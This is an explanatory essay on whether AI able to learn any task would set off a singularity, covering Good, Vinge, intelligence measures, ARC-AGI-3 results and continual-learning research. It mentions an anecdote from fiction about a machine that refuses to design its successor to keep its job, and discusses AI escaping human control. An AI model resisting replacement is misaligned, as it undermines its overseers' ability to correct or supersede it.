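# Whether AI that can learn any new task would bring about a singularity, and what could delay it

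## The claim and where it comes from

The technological singularity usually means, roughly, a hypothetical future point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer follow or control what happens. Today's AI systems are strongest at the kinds of task their makers trained them on. One argument for expecting a singularity concerns a "general learner", an AI that could learn anything a person can, including work unrelated to its training, from about as much experience as a person needs. Since people can learn to do AI research, a general learner could too. It could then help build a better AI, which would be a better researcher in turn, and this cycle would continue until progress was too fast for people to follow or control.

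Each step in this argument could fail even if the others hold. An AI might learn new tasks as readily as a person does and still be a mediocre researcher, or it might be a brilliant researcher but spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. The argument is also much older than the systems people now apply it to, and the older versions start from different premises.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

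The term "singularity" came before the proposed mechanism. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long tribute to his late friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. People often cite this as the origin of the idea, but it is a single secondhand sentence in an obituary. Ulam did not mention thinking machines or explain why the acceleration should continue.

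Von Neumann came closer to a mechanism in his work on automata, machines that can build other machines. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), collected the relevant passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In lectures in 1949 von Neumann argued that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive. Two years later the computing pioneer Alan Turing described ways machines might learn and improve, and thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's version is perhaps the closest of the early ones to the modern claim, because it begins with learning.

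The British statistician I. J. Good combined these ideas in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), supposes that somebody has built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and has set it to designing a better one. Good wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Under Good's definition of learning, an organization with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. It can also improve the way it makes those changes, which Good called learning of type II. An AI that does AI research would be doing something like type II learning on a large scale.

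The version people usually quote is from six years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. From this Good directly inferred an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

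Good knew of two objections. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good granted that a machine of only average intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built at all, double the money would buy ultraintelligence. The factor of two is a guess. If the step from ordinary to superhuman ability cost a thousand times as much, a human-level machine would be much less likely to set off a singularity. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design its successor because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

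The 1965 argument has a gap that neither objection addresses. An explosion needs many rounds of better design, not just one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that the first AI creates a second, the second a third, and each has to be better than the last at AI research in particular. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement, a term he uses broadly enough to include cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon die away. Recursive self-improvement in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion.

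Good's premise is also stronger than the one in the modern claim. He assumes a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, which by definition includes designing machines. An AI that can learn any new task may know nothing about AI research when it is first switched on, and whether it would reach the frontier of the field is an empirical question.

Good's forecasts were too early. In the 1959 text he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. These misses should lower confidence in predicted dates, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an explosion would follow once such a machine existed, because that has never been tested.

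Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its present meaning at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Once such intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up and can include the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. Vinge compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. He argued that a mind running such simulations at much higher speed would be as big a change as the one from animals to people.

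Vinge listed four ways of getting there:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

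Close human-computer interfaces and biological enhancement would both make people more intelligent, which Vinge thought might well be easier than building AI from nothing. Good's definition measures an ultraintelligent machine against the cleverest human being, so if people get cleverer, the machine has further to go before it counts as ultraintelligent, even if its own progress has not slowed.

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended. Vinge also said the forecast could fail if hardware progress leveled off because nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. The world would then have very powerful computers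 but no runaway growth in intelligence.

### How a current AI model is made

Good and Vinge wrote about machines nobody had built. We need to know what a real AI's training is before we can ask whether it can learn something "unrelated to its training".

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Each contains a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they hold whatever the model retains from it.

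The first stage is pretraining. Engineers collect an enormous quantity of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. An algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns a good deal of grammar and chemistry without being explicitly taught either, because both help it predict the text.

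A pretrained network can continue text, but that alone doesn't make it useful, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. The model learns partly by imitating good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Developers favour tasks that a computer can score easily and reliably. Improvements increasingly come from post-training refinements for specific tasks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

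Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes a real case of this sequence. Anthropic trained the model on public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, which is a small example of AI helping to make AI. It then used post-training and fine-tuning to turn the network into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Along the way, it saved snapshots of the model, and it ran most of its tests on the final one.

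A model's weights normally stop changing when it is released. A model that handles a million conversations in a week ends the week with the same weights it started with. The developer may later use records of those conversations to train a new version, but that is another round of training, which the developer decides on and pays for. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, about two months before Anthropic published the card. If a user asks about something that happened in August, the model has to get the answer from outside its weights.

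A model can learn through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time: the user's instructions, any documents the user has supplied, the results of web searches, and the model's own output so far. If a user pastes in the rules of a newly invented board game, a good model can play it, often after a few corrections. But this memory is temporary, and in a new session without the rules, the model can no longer play the game. Software can partly make up for this by having the model write notes to a file and feeding them back in later, though the model itself still hasn't retained what it learned. Learning that continues after release and carries over from one session to the next is called continual learning.

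Good's imagined machine had no such break between training and use. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and he was roughly right about that. But its artificial synapses would keep changing while it worked. Each successful use would have a small chance of strengthening a connection, and a long period without use would have a small chance of weakening it. Good kept the chances small because otherwise the connections would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. He also conjectured that sleep replays and consolidates the day's most interesting activity. The classic argument was therefore about a machine that learns continually, unlike a standard language model, whose weights are fixed.

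All this makes "unrelated to its training" ambiguous. Suppose a company has a private programming language that appears nowhere on the internet. An employee gives a model the manual, and the model writes working code. The model had never seen the language, but it had been trained on vast amounts of other code in pretraining and probably on thousands of coding tasks afterwards. If its weights didn't change, it will also need the manual the next time it uses the language. This could fairly be described as either learning a new task or applying an old skill to new reading material.

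AI research raises the same difficulty. Current models are pretrained on many papers about AI and post-trained on a lot of programming, so the work is already fairly familiar to them. A developer could therefore reach Good's loop without a general learner, by training a model specifically to do AI research. Ord lists some early steps in this direction. Researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks and a faster way to multiply matrices, and more recently to write code for new AI systems and run experiments on improving them. These steps were still partial in July 2026, when Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

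### Two questions

Good's argument for a singularity begins with a machine that already surpasses humans. He doesn't explain how a system that can learn any new task would get that far, and he assumes that each improvement would lead to the next quickly enough to matter.

Good was already considering in 1959 what could delay the outcome if the argument holds. He feared that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, in which case the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Vinge doubted that anyone could deliberately delay the singularity. He argued that each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only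 ensures that someone else gets there first. Both were discussing how fast machines would advance. The human routes on Vinge's list could cause a different kind of delay, in which AI develops just as fast but people become harder to overtake.

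## What it means to learn a task unrelated to training

A general learner picks up a new task from about as much experience as a person would need. To tell whether a real system is one, we have to know how to measure experience and how different a task must be from the training before it counts as new. Most of the research on these two problems comes from people trying to define intelligence.

### What a skill cost to acquire

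A high test score doesn't show that a system learns well. As the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) pointed out, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either with huge amounts of training data or by building their own knowledge of the task into the program. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some chosen range of tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page about the tests that grew out of this work, boils the definition down to how quickly you can learn new skills. In simplified form, the formula for one task is:

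efficiency = (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the practice material, so it is low if memorizing the practice examples would be enough. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before practising. Experience is the relevant information that practice offered and the system did not yet have. Information the system fails to absorb counts again when it reappears, so the formula distinguishes a fast learner that needs 10 steps from a slow one that needs 100. Chollet expresses difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the information in a good solution, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce that solution. The full formula averages over many tasks and different courses of practice.

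In an example with invented numbers, three systems learn a new card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its games against the same opponent. The generalization difficulty is 0.5 for all three, so the numerator of the formula is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| System | Practice games | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

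A, B and C differ in how efficiently they learned, although they would tie on a leaderboard. B needed a hundred times as many games as A and met the same lessons repeatedly before learning them. Its efficiency is a tenth of A's, rather than a hundredth, because many of its games contained nothing it still had to learn. C practised least, but its efficiency is lower than A's because its makers had already trained it on a nearly identical game.

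Whether B's slowness matters depends on how long practice takes. If a computer can play 5,000 games overnight, the owner may not care. If each attempt is an experiment that takes a month, B will never get good. AI research includes both kinds of work.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue that discusses defining intelligence as efficient learning. One speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. I don't think the argument for a singularity depends on which definition is right, because it requires an AI that can learn new work, whatever else intelligence might include.

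### Average performance over every task

An older definition measures an agent's results but not the resources used to achieve them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess, so learning still raises its score.

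The score adds up the agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer is limited:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe counts 128 times as much as one that takes 10. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has a low K, because a very short program can print it.

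The two definitions disagree most sharply about a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which contains only a gigantic look-up table of questions and answers. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a table worked well in a huge range of environments, it would be highly intelligent, however inefficiently it worked. The table would do badly by Chollet's formula, since all of its skill comes from priors. Legg and Hutter's answer is reasonable if you want to know what a system can do to the world. But the table isn't a general learner, because it can't learn a job that its makers left out.

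Researchers also disagree about which tasks should count. The sum covers every computable environment, including vast numbers that no person would ever face. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well compared with some algorithms, because so much of the brain specializes in handling information from the human senses. Chollet thinks a measure only makes sense relative to a stated range of tasks, and he built his test, ARC, around knowledge close to what people are born with. Its puzzles give the solver about three examples of a hidden rule. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, allows for a similar restriction to tasks of "current and future human interest". That is the sensible range for a general learner, since the definition compares it with a person.

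Nobody can calculate the universal score, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

### Why no learner can start from nothing

The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results that David Wolpert first published in the 1990s, imply that a system could not learn a task that had nothing to do with anything it knew.

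*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through a small example in which a learner makes three predictions, each with two possible outcomes, so there are eight possible sequences of outcomes. Whatever method the learner uses, it makes no mistakes in one of the eight sequences, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight are equally likely, its average error is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) ÷ 8 = 1/2, the same as guessing by coin toss. A learner that expects patterns to continue does better than this when they do, but the equally likely cases where they break cancel out the gain.

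The same thing happens on a larger scale. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every situation in which a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) does well on examples it hasn't seen, there is an opposite one in which it does correspondingly badly. Averaged over all situations, no classifier beats random guessing on new examples.

The argument that the no-free-lunch theorem makes general intelligence impossible rests on a weak assumption, that every possible world is equally likely. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure of intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. They use a number sequence to show why a preference for simplicity is reasonable. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58.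 Both answers fit the data equally well, and we choose 10 because we expect the world to be simple.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general bias towards simplicity lets one algorithm do well on all structured problems, meaning those whose data could be reproduced by a program shorter than the data itself. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well a learner generalizes depends on how closely its assumptions are "aligned" with the real world. So the No Free Lunch theorems don't rule out a learner that can handle almost anything people do, as people themselves already can.

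The theorems do rule out a literal reading of "unrelated to its training". If a task had no connection to anything a learner knew or assumed, every answer to a new case would look equally plausible. The learner could memorize the cases it had seen but would have to guess the rest, and so would a person. When someone learns a strange new job in a week, they can do so because the job shares a lot with things they already understand, such as language, counting and what other people want.

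"Unrelated" therefore has to be a matter of degree. Chollet's framework includes a formal distance between tasks, based on how much must be added to the solution of one to get the solution of the other. Suppose a good strategy for a card game takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but only 150 bits for someone who knows bridge. The game is then 15% new to a bridge player.

### Degrees of novelty

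A model trained to keep the accounts of small shops, for example, could go beyond its training in several ways, listed here from least to most demanding.

1. It could handle a new instance of a known task, such as next month's receipts. The figures are new and the method is the same.
2. It could transfer its skill to a related task, such as the accounts of a charity, which receives donations instead of making sales.
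3. It could learn within its context window. An employee pastes in the firm's odd system of expense codes with a few worked examples, and the model uses the codes correctly for the rest of the session.
4. It could learn by written notes. The model records in a file that a certain supplier tends to bill twice, and in a later session it reads the file and catches a duplicate.
5. Its weights could change. After months of corrections, further training builds the experience into the network, which then picks out suspicious invoices that no note describes.

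This list mixes two scales. A new instance differs from a transfer in how far the task is from the training, whereas context, notes and weights differ in how long they keep what is learned and what kinds of things they can hold. The scales can vary separately. A model might learn something very unfamiliar from its context and lose it an hour later, and a developer might update the weights using only more shop receipts. When somebody reports that an AI has learned a new task, it helps to know both how new the task was and what the AI could still do the following week.

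Chollet's own scale measures only how far new situations are from those a system has already encountered. The lowest level is for programs that face no uncertainty, such as a tic-tac-toe player with every position worked out in advance. A program that tells new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs generalizes locally. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalize broadly. People generalize further, handling situations that share only abstract features with their past. Chollet also asks whether the developers anticipated the task. If they did, and prepared the system for it, the task may be new to the system, but the developers deserve the credit. This is difficult to judge for large language models because no one has read all the text they trained on.

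A general learner has to be able to learn tasks that differ more than slightly from familiar ones, and it has to keep the skill for as long as the job lasts. Under this definition, the skill can be stored anywhere, so the learner could rely on notes if they worked as well as practice.

### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objects that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, is defined entirely by what it can do. "Intelligence" often means the capacity to learn instead, and Drexler holds that the two are separable both in principle and in practice. In an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described the contrast as one between "general learning and universal competence". A bright ten-year-old may learn quickly but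 not yet be able to do much, while a surgeon close to retirement may be superb at familiar operations but slow to learn a new one. With AI the separation can be complete, because a developer can do all the training in one place and then run copies with fixed weights everywhere else.

A model can have thousands of skills and still be unable to learn new ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was an extreme case, with only one skill. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Adding thousands of other fixed skills would make the machine far more valuable without making it a general learner.

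Legg and Hutter describe a simple agent that learns quickly by keeping a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. It picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Their measure ranks this agent above Deep Blue because the agent can exploit at least some regularity in almost any environment. It is far from a general learner, but it shows that a system can learn with almost no knowledge.

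The phrase "as much experience as a person would need" also leaves unclear how much the person already knows, which matters when judging a fast learner with little knowledge. Someone who becomes a competent AI researcher in three years has usually had about twenty years of education first. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) handles a similar problem by comparing systems only when they have access to equivalent knowledge and the same computing budget. It counts a system as more intelligent if its hypotheses more often pass the test. The fair comparison for a general learner is likewise with a person who starts the job with roughly the same relevant knowledge.

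A language model learns far less efficiently than any child if the trillions of tokens it reads in pretraining count as experience, but it may look very efficient if they count as background, like a person's schooling. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about the theoretical ideal that maximizes the universal score. Because the ideal is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with another learning algorithm, and a trained model should be compared with a version of the ideal that has had the same training data. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a finished model could learn AI research should count only the experience the model gets after it starts the job, because pretraining is already complete.

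Drexler's distinction also makes it less obvious what counts as the learner. He treats the ability to learn as one more capability, and general intelligence as the general ability to develop new ones. An automated service could take a description of any new task, gather data and train a specialist model to do it. The service as a whole would acquire new skills, even though none of the specialists would learn anything after release. It would meet the definition if it needed only about as much experience as a person would.

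In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a student who has never touched a saxophone. She tries to play one, writes down everything she has learned, and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries once, adds to the notes, and leaves too. Patel argues that however many students take a turn, no set of notes would let the next one play well on the first attempt, because the same person has to practise more than once. He thinks many workplace skills are similar, and that AI systems that can only leave files for their next session will not do whole jobs as well as people.

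The analogy with learning the saxophone is strongest for physical skills. It is weaker for facts, because a reader can immediately use a note saying that a supplier bills twice. Language models can also take in far more text at once than a music student can. AI research seems to require both facts and practiced skill. Researchers pass on results, code and failed approaches in writing, and a newcomer can use them immediately. Judging which of twenty plausible experiments is worth running is more like playing the saxophone, and researchers usually learn to do it by choosing badly many times. If that judgment can't be written down, a model with fixed weights would need to have acquired it in training, however good its notes were.

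## How well current AI learns new tasks

By December 2026 the best AI models could work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. But what they learned stayed in their context windows and notes, and there was no good public evidence that any leading model updated its weights from such experience while people used it.

### Learning a game with no instructions

The evidence about games comes from ARC-AGI-3, the version of Chollet's test that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Earlier versions showed the solver a few worked examples of a hidden rule, but this one puts the player in a simple turn-based video game without explaining how it works or how to win. The player has to try the controls, guess the goal from what happens, and plan a way to reach it. Chollet (2026) kept language and outside knowledge out of the games, so players need only basic concepts such as objects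 and counting.

An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person. For each level the formula is

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and only actions that change the game count, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The AI can therefore think for as long as it likes between moves. The score reflects how much experience of the game the AI needed, which is what matters for a general learner, and ignores how much computing it spent on making sense of that experience.

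ARC Prize has changed the human baseline in the formula since the launch. It first used the second-best of ten first-time players. It then found a level where one unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The newer baseline is the median among people who finished the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Because the median excludes people who failed the level, the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person's performance. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did.

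In March, the best of four leading models scored 0.37%. The table shows how quickly that changed. Its December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

| Model | Standard setup | With the maker's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
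| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (before December) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The looser human baseline explains very little of this rise. Even if the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the squared formula would at most quadruple a score, and four times GPT-5.5's score is still under 2%.

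### Memory made much of the difference

ARC Prize reviewed 160 of the spring's failed runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82, in which Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out from these facts that it had to line up the container before dipping it to copy a target picture. Both models also kept mistaking new games for ones from their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules.

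Some of the later failures happened because the official test software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to keep working out the game afresh. OpenAI ran the model again with two general-purpose settings, one that keeps the reasoning from move to move and another, called compaction, that summarizes old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 38.3% in OpenAI's run, compared with 7.8% in the official one. Different testers produced these figures, so the gap may not be due to the settings alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

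Chollet did not consider this cheating. He ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. There is good reason to exclude software built for the benchmark, because the people who build it can do the learning for the model. With a hand-crafted setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its helpers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

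ARC Prize later ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra both ways, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction. With these memory features, the model scored 96.7% at the lowest effort level, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at the highest. On these games, the memory features raised the score much more than longer reasoning about each move did.

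Astra also learned quickly. With the memory features on and reasoning at its highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. Within months of the launch, this result disproved ARC Prize's forecast that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

In a separate run, Astra could write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This looks much like how a scientist builds a model of something unfamiliar. The human players had no code or scratch paper, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's in this run.

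Astra cost more per game than people did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. Since 25 of the 135 games are public, the set it played can't have contained more than 110, so the run cost at least $170 a game. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to at most about $18 a game. Astra's cost is high for solving puzzles, but it would matter much less if the same ability carried over to research, where a skilled person's time costs far more.

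### What the games leave out

At nine games in 90 minutes, ARC-AGI-3 compares what an AI and a person can learn in about ten minutes, whereas learning a profession takes years. A model can hold everything that happens in a short game in its context window, so the test hardly measures long-term memory for new information, which models with fixed weights lack.

The games also differ from most work in that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. An AI researcher gets noisy results and often has to decide what would count as success. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was a general learner. It is developing a successor to the games for early 2027, which will test whether models can create new ideas.

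How new the games were to the later models is also unclear. The format became public in March, so developers could have trained on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

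In Chollet's formula, part of Opus 5's apparent speed may come from priors, just as a card player learns a game faster after being taught a nearly identical one. This is evidence about one model, and stronger ones have come out since. Still, scoring better than the median person on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't establish that a model is better than the median person at learning.

### Slips on easy questions

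An AI that learns quickly can still be unreliable. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a set of 544 elementary questions, some with images, covering 20 basic abilities. One question asks for the color of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slight variations of a question, their average fell to 86%. A model that made errors at random 3% of the time would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, so the drop needn't mean that the models only appeared to understand. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a model to do a long job unsupervised.

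Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, probably because it rarely corrects a misread letter.

The exam measures skill rather than learning. A person who keeps misreading signs can improve with practice, but a model with fixed weights mostly improves only when its developer trains it again. Developers do retrain their models, and Google noted significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

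### Why new training erases old skills

An obvious remedy would be to keep training the model on what it encounters in use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new erases what it learned before.

A network with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this happens. Suppose it does task A correctly when *u* + *v* = 2 and task B correctly when *u* = 0, and training on task A has left both weights at 1. If the developer then trains it only on task B, *u* falls to 0 and *v* stays at 1, because *v* has no effect on task B. The network has learned task B, but on task A it now gives 1 instead of 2. It could have done both tasks with *u* = 0 and *v* = 2, but no example from task B pushed *v* towards 2.

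A large model has billions of weights instead of two, but its skills share them in the same way. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it gets worse in larger language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer. Human brains avoid the worst of it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

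The oldest fix is to mix old examples in with the new ones. In the small network, training on both tasks together would give *u* = 0 and *v* = 2. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. LoRA can adjust its behaviour with two 4,000-by-8 tables, which together hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the tables restores the original model exactly. Google lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way. The method suits small changes better than large ones. Transformer compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which would need an unwieldy number of them to become a motorcycle repair manual.

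### Models that train themselves

Newer methods give the model a larger part in its own training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, which works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, such as a list of things the passage implies.
2. A short training run uses the notes to change the model's weights.
3. The researchers take the passage away and ask questions about it.
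4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that led to correct answers.

The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on the notes it had learned to write raised this to 47.0%, slightly better than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. So a model can learn how to teach itself, at least when somebody supplies the passage and marks the answers. However, the model still forgot what it had learned with SEAL, and its accuracy on earlier passages declined as the researchers gave it new ones.

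Test-time training avoids forgetting by discarding what the model learns after each task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried it on the original ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, they hid one of the worked examples and trained the model to predict it from the others, then did the same with rotated and flipped copies to get more training data. After the model answered, they restored its original weights before the next puzzle. This raised a fairly small model's score to 53% on the public validation puzzles, which shows that changing weights can help even with a handful of examples. But because the weights are reset each time, the model doesn't get better at new puzzles as it solves more of them.

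Google's researchers have tried to design networks that could keep what they learn. Titans, published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a large frozen one. The small network changes its own weights during use whenever it predicts its input badly. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, arranges the network in fast and slow layers, so that the fast ones can absorb new information immediately while the slow ones preserve old knowledge, a division of labour similar to the brain's.

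A model built this way, called HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, including tests of how well it retained what it had learned. But the largest version had about 1.3 billion weights, compared with perhaps a trillion in leading models, and the experiments did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that it was enough.

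Liu lists other gaps besides forgetting. A system that learned as people do would have to gather training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and decide which parts of itself to change. In all the experiments above, people did most of this for the model.

### Released models

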